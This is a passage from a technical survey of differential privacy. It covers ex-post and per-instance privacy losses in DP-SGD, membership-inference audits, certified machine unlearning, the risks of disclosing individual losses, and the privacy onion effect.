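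To see why, compare a run on dataset D with the number k to a run on the neighbour D′ with k + 1. Raising k by 1 lowers a rival's probability of running by a factor of e^(ε_j), where ε_j is the rival's epsilon. Changing one record can raise the rival's probability of beating the winner, if it runs, by at most the same factor. The rival is therefore no more likely to beat the winner on D′ than on D, so it adds nothing to the loss. The change in k adds ε′, and the winner adds 2ε_i, because its result may be less likely on D′ and it is also less likely to run.

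The factor of 2 seems unavoidable, because Liu and Talwar showed that even tuning an ordinary private algorithm requires about 2ε under weak assumptions. A small ε′ also makes the search inefficient, because k is then usually large and the algorithm skips most candidates. Developers can compensate by listing each candidate many times. Suppose one run in ten of some candidate gives a good model, and the developer wants a 90 per cent chance of finding one. If ε′ equals that candidate's epsilon, the theorem requires 600 copies of the candidate, and this number grows exponentially with the ratio of ε_i to ε′.

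Ghazi and colleagues compared their method with the Brownian mechanism and with doubling on three tasks. The table gives the ex-post epsilon needed to reach a target, averaged over 100 runs with δ = 10⁻⁶.

| Dataset and target | Brownian mechanism | Doubling | Private tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, squared error of at most 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| MNIST, accuracy of at least 60 per cent | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
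| Gisette, accuracy of at least 40 per cent | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.23 |

The targets were easy. Gisette has two classes, so random guessing gets about half the answers right. The Brownian mechanism also used a different training method, because it can't be combined with DP-SGD, so the comparison partly measures the training methods. The order was reversed on a task that suits Gaussian noise. With a fixed budget for releasing counts, the Brownian mechanism returned about 270 on the largest synthetic dataset, while private tuning returned 52.

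Developers usually check accuracy on validation data the model hasn't seen, and if those data are private too, the check has its own privacy loss. Räisä and colleagues addressed this problem. Each person's record is in either the training data or the validation data, so the total loss is the larger of the two losses, not their sum. They used this to generate synthetic census records, raising the Rényi bound in seven steps from 0.01 to 1 until a classifier trained on the synthetic data was accurate enough. The classifier met the accuracy targets only approximately because the check itself is noisy. At the Rényi order of 20 they used and a δ of one in 100,000, the hundredfold range in the Rényi bound corresponds to epsilons from only about 0.6 to 1.6, so stopping early reduced the privacy loss much less than the Rényi figures suggest.

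### Agreeing to an unknown price

An ex-post bound covers everyone, but it doesn't help a person who must decide beforehand whether to contribute their data. The regression method by Ligett and colleagues publishes the exact solution if none of the private models is accurate enough. The ex-post bound is then infinite, so a person who agrees to the procedure has no guaranteed limit on their privacy loss.

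The privacy loss also depends on the data. Rogers and colleagues aimed for an error of 10 per cent in their synthetic-data tests, and their stopping rule accepts a count when it is at least 21 times the standard deviation of the noise. A count of 2,100 passes with a standard deviation of 100, but a count of 210 needs a standard deviation of 10. With a δ of one in a million, epsilon is about 0.05 for the larger count and 0.5 for the smaller. Members of small groups therefore lose the most privacy when every group's count must have the same relative error, and they can't know in advance how small their group will be.

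The usual reply is that the data holder can cap the ex-post bound. An algorithm whose ex-post bound never exceeds 1 satisfies ordinary differential privacy with an epsilon of 1, which the data holder can promise everyone before collecting any data. After the release, people can use the ex-post bound to see whether their actual exposure was lower. The cap answers the objection, but the data holder can no longer guarantee accuracy. If reaching the accuracy target would require an epsilon above 1, the data holder has to refuse to answer or publish a less accurate answer.

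*ReBound* (Lahjouji, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles this conflict by negotiating with analysts. They ask questions such as whether a region has more than 100 flu cases, and say how often the answer may be wrong. If the answer would break the cap, the system offers one with a higher error rate. It also reuses earlier noisy results when an analyst asks a related question. In preliminary tests on New York taxi data, this reduced the total privacy loss by 70 to 75 per cent, and the system answered all ten questions in a session where a version without reuse answered three or four. But the caps in those tests were 10 and 15, which are too high to give much protection.

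Who benefits from a low ex-post loss depends on what the data holder does with the unused budget. If the hospital promises a cap of 1, stops at 0.2 and never uses the data again, its patients' loss stays at 0.2. With a filter, the hospital can instead use the remaining 0.8 for more analyses. Rogers and colleagues did this in the Reddit test, where the unused budget allowed 43 more counts while the users' guarantee stayed at an epsilon of 1.

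## Individual losses in models trained with noisy gradients

Ex-post bounds, like ordinary epsilons, are the same for everyone in the data. But when a data holder trains a neural network with DP-SGD, they can observe that some records affect the result far more than others. Researchers have tried to turn these observations into a privacy loss for each training example. Collecting the observations takes little computation, but it is hard to define a loss that they measure correctly.

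### Why the standard analysis overestimates most losses

At each step, DP-SGD updates the model with a noisy sum of clipped gradients from a random batch. As before, q is the probability that an example enters the batch, C is the clipping threshold and σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether the data contain one extra example, whose clipped gradient has norm g. With probability 1 − q the batch leaves the example out, and the sum is the same as it would be without it. With probability q the example shifts the sum by g. The attacker therefore has to tell a bell curve from a mixture of the same curve and a shifted copy. At order 2, the Rényi loss for this step is

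log( 1 + q² · (e^(g²/σ²) − 1) )

When q is 1 per cent and C and σ are both 1, an example whose gradient always has norm 1 has a privacy loss of about 1.7 over 10,000 steps. If the norm is always 0.2, the loss is about 0.04, roughly forty times less.

The standard analysis uses g = C for every example at every step. A guarantee for all datasets needs this assumption, because some dataset could always contain an example with such a long gradient. Real gradients usually shrink as the model learns, so most examples lose less privacy than the analysis assumes. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) points out that the analysis is also pessimistic in assuming the attacker sees every intermediate model, although many data holders publish only the last one.

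### Following one training run

Yu and colleagues replaced the clipping threshold with the gradient norms that they recorded during training. Their output-specific individual loss fixes an example d and a set R of possible outputs. An algorithm A has a loss of ε at R for d, with a small δ, if for every dataset D and every set S of outputs within R,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D ∪ {d}) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. For DP-SGD, the output is the whole sequence of T models. R contains every sequence that begins with the T − 1 models the run actually produced and ends with any last model. Fixing these models also fixes the gradient of d at every step, whatever else is in the dataset. The Rényi losses of the steps are then known numbers, and their sum converts into an ε in the usual way.

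The accounting runs alongside DP-SGD and leaves the training unchanged:

1. It computes the gradient norm of every example at the current model and caps it at C.
2. It rounds each norm to a multiple of C/100.
3. It computes the Rényi loss for each rounded norm and adds it to the total for every example with that norm.

Rounding the norms makes the method practical. Computing the exact loss of a step requires a numerical calculation for each distinct norm. With 50,000 images and norms updated once in each of 200 passes through the data, the ten million calculations took more than seven hours. Rounding leaves at most a hundred distinct norms, which reduced the time to less than three seconds.

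Calculating every example's gradient at every step would still require too much computation, so Yu and colleagues updated the norms a few times per pass through the data and reused them in between. For 1,000 randomly chosen examples, the estimated and exact losses had a correlation above 0.99, even with one update every two passes. A data holder who wants exact values can clip each gradient to its own estimated norm, which changed the accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 74.1 to 74.0 per cent.

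### The losses Yu and colleagues found

These 2022 experiments used small image datasets, but they were the first to show how much privacy loss under DP-SGD varies between individuals. The table gives ε at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case ε | 7.8 | 2.4 |
| Average | 5.9 | 0.69 |
| Median | 6.7 | 0.43 |
| Value that 10 per cent of examples stay below | 2.7 | 0.24 |
| Share of examples at the worst case | about 35% | about 3% |

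The lowest ε on CIFAR-10 was 1.0. If they were ordinary differential privacy guarantees, ε values of 1.0 and 7.8 would limit an attacker's accuracy to 73 and 99.96 per cent respectively. MNIST is an easier task, so the model quickly fits most of its images and their gradients shrink early.

The spread also depends on the clipping threshold, which Yu and colleagues varied on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network. Nearly 70 per cent of the images reached the worst-case privacy loss when the threshold was a tenth of the median gradient norm at the start of training, compared with about 2 per cent when it was one and a half times the median. A lower threshold shortens more gradients to the same length, so the computed losses of different examples vary less.

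Examples that the model fits badly lose the most privacy. The correlation between an example's ε and the logarithm of its final training loss was above 0.9 on all the datasets. The same pattern held for groups. Cats had the lowest test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and an average ε 44.2 per cent higher than that of automobiles, which had the highest accuracy. When models were trained to predict gender from photographs of faces, the average ε of the racial group with the lowest accuracy was 35.1 per cent above that of the group with the highest. Yu and colleagues point out that giving more weight to the examples the model fits badly, a common remedy for unequal accuracy, would raise those examples' privacy losses further.

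### What changes when the models are random

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2023) object in *Gradients Look Alike* that Yu and colleagues' guarantee would hold only if the intermediate models were not random. In DP-SGD they are random, and an example's gradient at each step depends on the noise added in earlier steps.

With Gaussian noise, any exact sequence of models has probability zero, so the definition's inequality is trivially true unless one reads it in terms of probability densities. Even then, the densities describe a hypothetical procedure that draws fresh noise at each of the models one real run visited. The δ is therefore a probability under this procedure, not under real training.

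The value isn't an ex-post loss either, because Yu and colleagues' method uses only the norms of the gradients. If the noise pointed along the example's gradient at most steps of the run, the resulting models would be strong evidence that the example was in the data, and if it pointed the other way, they would be evidence against it. The method would assign the same ε in both cases if the gradient norms were the same.

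Feldman and Zrnic's composition theorem allows losses that depend on earlier noise, but it requires a limit on their sum that holds in every possible run. A filter enforces such a limit by dropping examples. Plain DP-SGD does not enforce one, and Thudi and colleagues note that the largest possible sum may equal the total from the standard analysis. This could happen because Gaussian noise can, with tiny probability, push the model almost anywhere, including to places where an example's gradient reaches the clipping threshold.

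### Sensitivity distributions

Thudi and colleagues instead bound the per-instance loss for a fixed dataset and a fixed example, with training left random. Starting with a single step, they take a random batch of the other data, compute the update with and without the example, and measure the distance between the two updates. They call the probability distribution of this distance over all random batches the *sensitivity distribution*. The standard analysis uses only an upper limit on the distance that holds for any data.

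The distribution is most informative when the update is the mean of the gradients in the batch. Suppose gradients are single numbers, the example's gradient is 1, and the other 100 gradients in the batch average 0.9. Adding the example raises the mean by about 0.001. If the only other gradient in the batch were −1, adding the example would raise the mean from −1 to 0. A worst-case analysis must cover that second case, even if batches usually contain more than a hundred examples. Thudi and colleagues' bound for the mean instead averages over batches, so an example that resembles many others gets a much smaller loss.

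On CIFAR-10, the individual bound for the mean of the gradients was less than a tenth of the worst-case bound in the middle and at the end of training. Larger batches also lowered the individual bound, whereas in ordinary DP-SGD a higher sampling rate raises the loss. But the worst-case loss for the mean is very high to begin with. An ordinary guarantee would require so much noise that using the mean is impractical, so developers use the sum of the gradients divided by a fixed number.

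With the sum, adding an example shifts the update by that example's gradient, regardless of the rest of the batch. The sensitivity distribution is therefore a single value, g, and the bound on a step is the usual formula with g in place of C, as in Yu and colleagues' accounting. Similar examples still lower the bound, but only indirectly, because a model that has learned from many of them fits the new one well, which makes the new example's gradient small.

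### Adding up expected losses

The new element for ordinary DP-SGD is a composition theorem. Let D_t be the example's Rényi loss at step t, given the model the run has reached. It is a random number because the model is random. For a run of n steps, one can write the bound on the total Rényi loss of order α as

sum over t of 1/(p(α_t − 1)) · log E[ exp( p(α_t − 1) · D_t ) ]

with the expectation over the models that training can reach by step t. The number p is any value above 1, and D_t uses a raised order, α_t = 1 + (α − 1) · (p/(p − 1))^(n − t). The data holder needs this bound for runs with the example and for runs without it, and the larger of the two is the per-instance loss.

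If D_t were the same in every run, each term would reduce to D_t and the theorem would add the losses, at somewhat higher orders. When D_t varies, the exponential gives high values extra weight, and as p grows the formula approaches the worst case over models. A small p brings it closer to an ordinary average but makes the orders grow rapidly. With p = 2, α_t − 1 doubles for every step back from the end, so twenty steps back it is about a million times larger, and for Gaussian noise the loss grows in proportion to the order.

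Thudi and colleagues chose p = 3n, which keeps every order below 2α. With this choice, however, the theorem reduces an example's loss only if its gradient is small in practically every run. Suppose α = 8 and a run has a worst-case Rényi loss of 8, spread evenly over the steps. In the last term of the sum, p(α − 1) times the worst-case loss of one step is 168. If an example has no loss at that step in 99 runs out of 100 and the worst-case loss in the other, the formula gives 97 per cent of the worst-case loss. If the worst-case loss occurs in only one run in a million, the formula still gives 92 per cent.

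### What repeated training showed

Since nobody can calculate these expectations for a neural network, Thudi and colleagues estimated them by training the same network about ten times. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, usually with a worst-case ε of 10.

On MNIST, the average loss per step fell further below the standard value as training went on. For 500 CIFAR-10 images whose losses were computed at single steps, most improvements came in the second half of training, and some losses were less than a tenth of the standard value. In the first few steps the new bound was worse than the standard one, because the gradients were still large and the theorem raises the order most for the earliest steps. Correctly classified images had lower losses on average than misclassified ones, and the difference was largest near the end. This agrees with the pattern Yu and colleagues found by following a single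 run.

For the tenth of the MNIST images with the smallest sensitivity, the privacy loss relative to the standard value was much lower when training used less noise (ε = 10) than when it used more (ε = 1). Thudi and colleagues conclude that more noise is not always better for an individual example. A noisier model may fit the example less well and so keep producing large gradients for it.

These figures are estimates of an upper bound, not proven bounds. Thudi and colleagues report narrow confidence intervals for most of the examples they tested. But ten runs would miss a one-in-a-hundred model about 90 per cent of the time, and in the calculation above such a model determines almost all of the loss. The method also takes a lot of computation. The same runs on the full dataset can be reused for every example, but estimating the loss in the opposite direction requires new runs without the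 example in question. Thudi and colleagues describe their work as an existence result and leave a fast accounting method to others.

They also warn against acting on the measurements. A data holder can measure per-instance losses internally and publish the model as planned without weakening the ordinary guarantee. But if the holder drops the most exposed examples and trains again, the published model depends on the measurements, which depend on everyone's data. Dropping those examples may not reduce the exposure either, because Carlini and colleagues found that removing the most vulnerable examples tends to expose others, which they called the *privacy onion effect*.

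### What attacks measure for a single example

Membership inference attacks give a lower bound on privacy loss. *Canaries in the Bank*, a 2026 work on auditing, derives the standard formula directly from the definition of differential privacy. If an attack detects an example in a share TPR of the runs that include it, and wrongly reports it in a share FPR of the runs that don't, then

ε ≥ log( (TPR − δ) / FPR )

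If an attack detects an example half the time, with false alarms in 1 per cent of runs, ε is at least about 3.9. Both rates are estimates, so an auditor has to use cautious confidence limits for them. Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with an example and 1,000 without it, and the attack never makes a mistake. With 97.5 per cent confidence limits on each rate, the lower bound is still only about 5.6, so even these 2,000 training runs could not confirm that one CIFAR-10 image has an ε of 7.8.

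For artificial examples, the lower bounds on privacy loss found by audits nearly match the proven upper bounds. Auditors plant a *canary*, such as a mislabelled image, and test whether the model has memorised it. According to Modi and colleagues, such audits have come within about 30 per cent of the proven ε of DP-SGD, some of them with access only to the final model. The standard analysis is therefore close to correct for the worst examples, and the low privacy losses of ordinary images reflect a real difference between examples.

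For an ordinary example, the strongest attacks use shadow models, as in the tests by Kaiser and colleagues. These attacks measure a different quantity from the one Thudi and colleagues bound. An attack score averages over many random datasets and depends only on the final model's outputs, while the bound applies to the per-instance loss for one fixed dataset and covers the release of every intermediate model. If the attack score is low and the upper bound is much higher, the gap therefore doesn't show which is closer to the example's true loss.

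Attacks on privately trained models often show no differences. Yu and colleagues ran a simple attack that guesses an image was in the training data if the model's error on it is small. Without privacy protection, the attack was right for 79.7 per cent of cats and 61.4 per cent of ships, the class with the lowest average ε under private training. With DP-SGD, it was right close to 50 per cent of the time for every class. They note that stronger attacks come closer to the theoretical limits.

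More recent attacks on image generators had the same difficulty. *DIME* (2026) tested five on a diffusion model (one that generates images by gradually removing noise) trained on photographs of celebrities. Without DP-SGD, the attacks detected 10 to 22 per cent of the training images at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. With DP-SGD, they detected at most 1.8 per cent, whether ε was 1, 4 or 10. These rates are averages over 1,000 images, so a few exposed images could go unnoticed.

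Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, looked for a way to find exposed examples from a single model. For linear regression with Gaussian data, they calculated how much the squared error on an example falls, on average, when the example joins the training data. This is the signal that attackers use. With n examples and d coefficients, it is approximately

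2 · (structural error)² · leverage / (n − d)

The structural error is the distance between the example's outcome and the true regression line, and the leverage here measures how unusual the example's features are in the population. Wang found the same two factors when analyzing per-instance losses in regression.

For neural networks, Dorseuil and colleagues apply the same idea to the last layer, which is usually linear. Their score identified the examples most exposed to shadow-model attacks better than the training loss or the gradient norm did. Gradient norms determine an upper bound on the privacy loss from releasing all the noisy sums, but they are an imperfect guide to which examples are most exposed when an attacker sees only the finished model. The score ranks examples but doesn't give each one an ε, and Dorseuil and colleagues describe estimating ε and δ for a single example as an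 open problem.

A low audit result can also mean that the audit is weak. Modi and colleagues built a version of DP-SGD that filters out suspicious examples during training. It scores each example using only that example and the privately trained model, which let them prove that filtering leaves the ordinary guarantee unchanged. Filtering reduced accuracy negligibly, and when they audited the method with a wide range of planted images, the lower bound on ε fell to nearly zero. They write that either the true privacy loss is far below the proven one or existing audits fail to detect some of it. They don't treat the audited value as a guarantee, because new attacks can raise it.

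### Per-instance losses and deleting data from a model

Per-instance losses are better suited to *machine unlearning*, which tries to remove an example's influence from a trained model without retraining from scratch. A deletion request concerns a known person in a known dataset, so the relevant loss is the one for that pair. If the models trained with and without the example are already almost indistinguishable, there is little to remove. Under a simple rule from Thudi and colleagues, the data holder keeps the current model as long as the accumulated divergence is small enough and otherwise retrains. The rule does not yet save computation, because checking the divergence also takes a lot of it.

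A common alternative is to continue training on the remaining data and let the influence of the deleted example fade. *Langevin Unlearning* (2024) analysed this method with noise at every step, starting from the worst-case privacy loss of the original training. *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning* (Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the worst-case loss with the per-instance one. Its bound on the number of extra steps grows with the logarithm of the example's loss. When that loss dominates the bound, a tenfold increase in it adds a fixed number of steps.

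Sepahvand and colleagues estimated the privacy losses from 35 saved models of a single training run, ranked the examples in CIFAR-10 and in SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and formed five groups of 1,000 with increasing average loss. The model took longer to forget groups with higher losses, that is, to come within 5 per cent of a model trained without the group, for instance in accuracy on the deleted examples. The order also held for ordinary training without added noise, which the theory doesn't cover. For that case, they calculated the losses as if a small amount of noise had been added. Ranking by these losses also found examples that were harder to forget than those chosen by simpler measures, such as the average gradient norm.

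These results support using the losses to rank examples, but they don't certify that a model has forgotten anything, since one run can't establish an expectation over all runs. The theory also covers only single examples. Sepahvand and colleagues tried the available bounds for whole groups, but these didn't distinguish groups that took very different amounts of time to forget.

*Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) does provide certificates, but for a narrower class of models. It compares two procedures that end with the same number of noisy steps on the remaining data. One starts from a model trained with the deleted example, and the other from a model trained without it. The certificate limits how well anyone can tell the two resulting models apart.

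The analysis assumes that each gradient step never moves two models further apart, as in convex problems with a suitable step size. When steps bring models closer together, the influence of early training fades. If training uses no noise, the data holder can record each example's gradient norm at every step and add up these norms, reducing the contributions of earlier steps accordingly. The noise needed to delete an example is proportional to its sum. The data holder has to store only one number per example, and the model needs noise only if someone deletes an example.

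Noisy training makes the gradient norms random, which is the difficulty Thudi and colleagues faced. Clipping would limit the norms, but the limit would be the same for every example. Benarroch and colleagues solved the problem only for ridge regression, where the prediction error at each step follows a known distribution. This let them calculate a limit for each example that holds at all steps with high probability.

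They tested this on a model that estimates distances in photographs of rooms, using 38,400 image patches as training examples. They trained only a final linear layer, on features from a large pretrained network. Deleting the median patch required 11 times less noise than the uniform level that would cover every patch. At an ε of 0.1, the model's typical error after deletion was between 0.8 and 3.0 metres for most of the patches they tested, compared with 4.5 metres under their own uniform calibration.

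The certificate covers only one deletion request, not a series. It also doesn't cover the information revealed by the noise level, which depends on the deleted example. Soria-Comas and colleagues' definition had a similar gap, because the real dataset determined the noise on both sides of its comparison. Benarroch and colleagues acknowledge the gap and separately evaluate the effect of disclosing the noise level. The method doesn't yet work for deep networks. Random batches, which DP-SGD relies on, also prevent such certificates, but batches processed in a fixed order don't.

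### When one example changes the others' gradients

Accounting by gradient norms assumes that adding an example leaves the other examples' gradients at that step unchanged. Some common network components break this assumption. Batch normalisation, for instance, rescales each example using statistics of the whole batch, and Yu and colleagues replaced it with a version that treats each example separately.

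*Sensitivity Inflation from Cross-Record Precision Routing in Private Quantized Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines quantized fine-tuning of language models, which saves memory by storing most of a model's numbers at low precision. If one record can affect the precision used in computations for the others, adding it changes their gradients too, and the sum of the clipped gradients can shift by more than the clipping threshold. Both the ordinary epsilon and any individual loss based on the record's own gradient norm are then too low.

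The evidence so far comes from a single training step on one small language model, OPT-125M, with one collection of children's stories. An audit of two million releases for the selected pair of neighbouring datasets found no violation of the advertised epsilon, but it was too small to detect one, which would take roughly 200 times as many releases.

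## Disclosing an individual loss and relying on it

A data holder who has measured someone's privacy loss may want to disclose it to them. But a per-instance loss depends on everyone's data, so disclosing it can reveal other people's records.

In the running example, the data holder publishes the maximum of 10, 40 and 90 with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 50. The person with 90 has a per-instance loss of 1, which is the squared shift in the maximum divided by 2,500. If the data holder tells them this number, they can work out that their record shifts the maximum by 50, so the next-highest value is 40. Had the person with 40 stayed out of the data, the disclosed loss would have been 80²/2,500, or 2.56. The person with 90 therefore learns for certain that somebody with 40 is in the data. The person with 40 has zero loss from the noisy maximum but an infinite loss from the disclosure.

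A loss of 0 reveals something too. It tells the person with 40 that somebody else has at least 40.

Wang calls the per-instance loss a "confidential certificate". The data holder can calculate it but shouldn't share it publicly or even with the people who contributed data. He left open how to publish such losses safely, a question Redberg and Wang took up in 2021.

### How one reported loss reveals an exact count

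The per-instance loss for a noisy count is harmless to report, because each person counted changes the total by 1 whatever the other records are. The ex-post per-instance loss also depends on the noise that was drawn, and Redberg and Wang show that reporting this loss is enough to reveal the true count.

Suppose the data holder publishes a count Q with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and the output is o. An attacker who knows that her own record is not in the data, and that it would add 1 to the count, asks for her ex-post per-instance loss. By the usual formula for Gaussian noise, it is |2o − 2Q − 1| / (2σ²). She knows o and σ, so she can solve for the count:

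Q = o − 1/2 ± σ² · loss

If the true count is 130, σ is 10 and the published number is 137.3, her loss is 0.068. Only true counts of 130 and 143.6 would give that loss, and a count must be a whole number. Disclosing her loss, though it is tiny, therefore removes all the noise that protected the people in the data. Rounding it to 0.07 hardly helps, since only 130 and 144 would then be possible.

### A loss that people can calculate for themselves

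Redberg and Wang avoid this leak by publishing a function instead of individual numbers. Anyone can apply the function to their own record to get an upper bound on their privacy loss. They did this for *objective perturbation*, a private way to train models such as logistic regression. The data holder adds a penalty of strength λ and a random linear term to the total prediction error, then publishes the coefficients that minimise the sum. The random term is the dot product of the coefficients and a vector b of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate.

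At the minimum, the gradient of the rest of the objective exactly cancels b. For a given dataset, only one noise vector could therefore have produced the published model. If a person joins the data, the required vector changes by g, the gradient of that person's prediction error at the published model. The privacy loss compares the probabilities of the two vectors, with a correction for how the model responds to noise. For a person who joins, it is

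| ‖g‖²/(2σ²) + G·g/σ² − log(1 + c·μ) |

Here G is the gradient of the objective without the random term, c is the curvature of the person's own prediction error, and μ is their leverage. When a person leaves, the signs of the second term and of c·μ flip.

Anyone who has the published model can calculate g and c from their own record. Other people's data affect the loss only through μ and G·g, and Redberg and Wang bound both without looking at the data. The penalty makes the objective's curvature at least λ in every direction, so μ is at most the squared length of the person's features divided by λ. G is −b, and g points along the person's features whichever model is released. The noise in that direction has standard deviation σ, so G·g is at most σ‖g‖√(2 log(2/ρ)), except with a small probability ρ.

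The table applies this bound to logistic regression with λ = 0.5 and σ ≈ 11, which give a worst-case epsilon of 1 at a δ of one in a million. The person's feature vector has length 1, and ρ is also one in a million.

| Probability that the model gives to the person's true outcome | Bound on their loss |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.12 |
| 70% | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.64 |

The bound is highest for people whose predictions are least certain, because the curvature is greatest there. Redberg and Wang found a similar pattern in the true losses on artificial data with two classes. When the published model was close to the noise-free one, the people nearest the boundary between the classes had the highest losses. But when Redberg and Wang rotated the published model far from the noise-free one, the people whose classes it predicted badly had the highest losses.

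This bound uses no privacy budget, because it depends only on the published model, the public settings and the person's own record. Even a large group of people who pooled their bounds would learn nothing about anyone else beyond what the model already reveals. However, the bound may be loose for a large dataset where many people have similar features, because a person's leverage may then be far below the limit that the penalty sets.

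### Paying for a more accurate report

The data holder can estimate the losses more accurately by using some of the privacy budget to release noisy versions of G and of the matrix that determines everyone's leverage. These extra releases have privacy losses of their own, but each person can calculate theirs from the published model and their own record, so the data holder doesn't need to publish anything more to report them.

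If the penalty is strong enough, then with high probability the reported loss is at least the true loss and at most 12 times the true loss plus a term for the added noise. A refined version also publishes a noisy lower limit on the curvature, and its factor falls from 12 towards 1 as the data determine the model more firmly. In a test on 1,000 artificial records with 50 features, a stronger penalty left the model's accuracy roughly unchanged.

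Redberg and Wang compared the two reports by training a model on the records of 30,000 credit-card clients to predict who would default on a payment. The total epsilon was 1 in both cases. When they used the bound that needs no extra privacy budget, all of it went to the model. When they used the report that does need extra budget, 0.2 went to the model, 0.7 to the noisy gradient and 0.1 to the noisy matrix.

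The report that used part of the privacy budget was much closer than the budget-free bound to the true losses from releasing the model. Each person's total reported loss, including the loss from the report, was comparable to the budget-free bound. But the report used four-fifths of the budget, which made the model less accurate. When Redberg and Wang gave the model four-fifths of the budget instead, the report was little better than the budget-free bound, or even worse. They see little reason to use budget on a report for logistic regression and similar models. For more general models, the budget-free bound gets weaker as the number of coefficients grows, so they recommend the report when there are many.

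### Why some losses are safe to disclose

Yu and colleagues proved that after training a model with DP-SGD, a data holder can tell each person their own output-specific individual loss without any further privacy loss for anyone else. This doesn't contradict the counting example, where the attacker's loss depends on the exact count, which the noise was supposed to hide. The loss that Yu and colleagues disclose depends only on the person's own record and the sequence of models that training produced, and the ordinary guarantee already covers that sequence. Anyone with both could calculate the loss, so it is post-processing.

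In the running example, the individual loss is equally safe to disclose. The person with 90 can calculate 90²/2,500 = 3.24 alone, and learns nothing from it about the other two.

The theorem assumes that the person receives the whole sequence of models along with their loss value. If they receive only the value, several sequences can lead to the same value, and the proof for output-specific losses no longer works. A similar merging of outputs broke the ex-post definition that Räisä and colleagues criticised. The ordinary epsilon still holds when the person receives only the value, because post-processing never weakens it.

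Every other input to the calculation has to be protected too. Yu and colleagues set the clipping threshold on two of their datasets to the median gradient norm at the start of training, which depends on everyone's data, but they leave this out of their privacy accounting. They point out that the median could be computed privately with little additional privacy loss. With an epsilon of 0.1, one private median was 15.82, compared with the true value of 15.73.

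The per-instance losses that Thudi and colleagues estimate for DP-SGD also require only the person's record and saved models. But the models come from about ten training runs, and the data holder would normally publish only one. The estimates are post-processing of every run, so a data holder who disclosed them would have to count the privacy loss of all of them.

An individual's privacy loss should be disclosed only to that person, because it depends on their record. For everybody else, the data holder can publish noisy summary statistics. At an epsilon of 0.1, Yu and colleagues released the average and several percentiles of the losses with errors of about 1 per cent. On MNIST, for example, they released a median of 0.436, compared with a true median of 0.431.

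### An attacker who does not know the other records

Suppose the person with 40 learns, without any leak, that their per-instance loss is 0. The noisy maximum has the same distribution with or without them, but this protects them only against an attacker who knows all the other records, only while those records stay the same, and only if the data holder chose the noise without using the losses.

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether the person with 40 is in the data, and thinks the other people's maximum is equally likely to be 0 or 90. The published number is 90. If the others' maximum is 90, this output is equally likely with and without the person. If it is 0, the person would raise the maximum to 40, which makes an output of 90 about three times as likely. Averaged over both possibilities, the output is 1.34 times as likely with the person as without them. The attacker's odds that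 the person is present rise by about 34 per cent, although the person's per-instance loss is 0.

An attacker who knows less about the dataset can learn more from the output. Wang proved that a small per-instance loss protects against an attacker with any side information, but his proof treats the dataset as fixed, so the only uncertainty is in the mechanism's fresh randomness, which side information can't help predict. The result doesn't cover attackers who also use the output to learn about the rest of the data.

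One reply is to bound the loss for every dataset that the attacker considers possible. Thudi and colleagues point out that attacks still fail if per-instance guarantees are strong for all the datasets the attacker might face. In the example, the odds rose by a factor of 1.34, which lies between the factors for the two possible datasets, 1 and about 3. An average of this kind cannot exceed the largest factor, as long as the attacker's beliefs about the other people don't depend on whether the target is present.

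How much this reply helps depends on what attackers know. If every attacker knows that somebody else has at least 30, the person with 40 can shift the maximum by at most 10, and their loss at order 2 is at most 0.04. If some attacker thinks the others might all have 0, the bound rises to 0.64, which is the individual loss. The data holder has to guess which datasets attackers consider possible, and the bound is too low if that guess is too narrow.

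### When other people leave the data

The person with 40 has a loss of 0 only because somebody else has a higher value. If the person with 90 withdraws and the data holder publishes a new noisy maximum, the person with 40 raises the maximum before noise from 10 to 40, and their loss is 0.36. If the person with 10 also withdraws, the loss is 0.64.

A data holder could plan for this by taking the largest loss over all the datasets that could remain after a given number of people leave. For the person with 40, this bound is 0 if nobody can leave, 0.36 if one person can and 0.64 if two can. Someone who wants protection regardless of who leaves therefore has to rely on the individual loss.

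Neural networks show a similar effect. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) trained 200,000 small image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, without differential privacy. They scored each of the 50,000 images by how often a shadow-model attack correctly guessed whether it was in the training half. Then they deleted the 5,000 most exposed images, trained new models and repeated the attack on the remaining 45,000.

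At a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent, the attack had detected 1.5 per cent of all training images. It had detected only 0.1 per cent of the 45,000 images that were kept, so deleting the other 5,000 should have made the models about 15 times harder to attack. After the deletion, however, the attack detected 0.6 per cent of the remaining images. Deleting the most vulnerable layer of images had exposed another layer underneath, which gave the effect its name.

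Carlini and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Deleting 5,000 random images barely changed the attack's success, so the smaller dataset wasn't the cause. Two separate sets of 100,000 models gave almost identical scores, so measurement noise wasn't the cause either. They suggest that unusual images are less exposed to the attack when the dataset also contains even more unusual ones that resemble them.

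They tested this by choosing, for each of ten newly exposed images, the 25 training images whose removal helped the attack most. Deleting all 5,000 images had raised the attack's average advantage on the ten from 0.42 to 0.80. Deleting only the 25 chosen for each raised it by 0.22, more than half of the full increase. Images that had been almost perfectly safe also became more vulnerable. For ten images where the attack had an advantage of 0.02, deleting 25 well-chosen others raised it to 0.14 on average.

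These scores are averages over many random training sets, so they are not per-instance losses, but they show that a person's measured exposure can depend on a handful of other records. Carlini and colleagues conclude that a privacy audit applies only to the exact dataset behind it, and that a reassuring result can give a false sense of security. They also describe a possible attack in which someone requests the deletion of chosen records to expose a particular person. Kaiser and colleagues similarly found that a person's exposure can depend on other people's privacy budgets.

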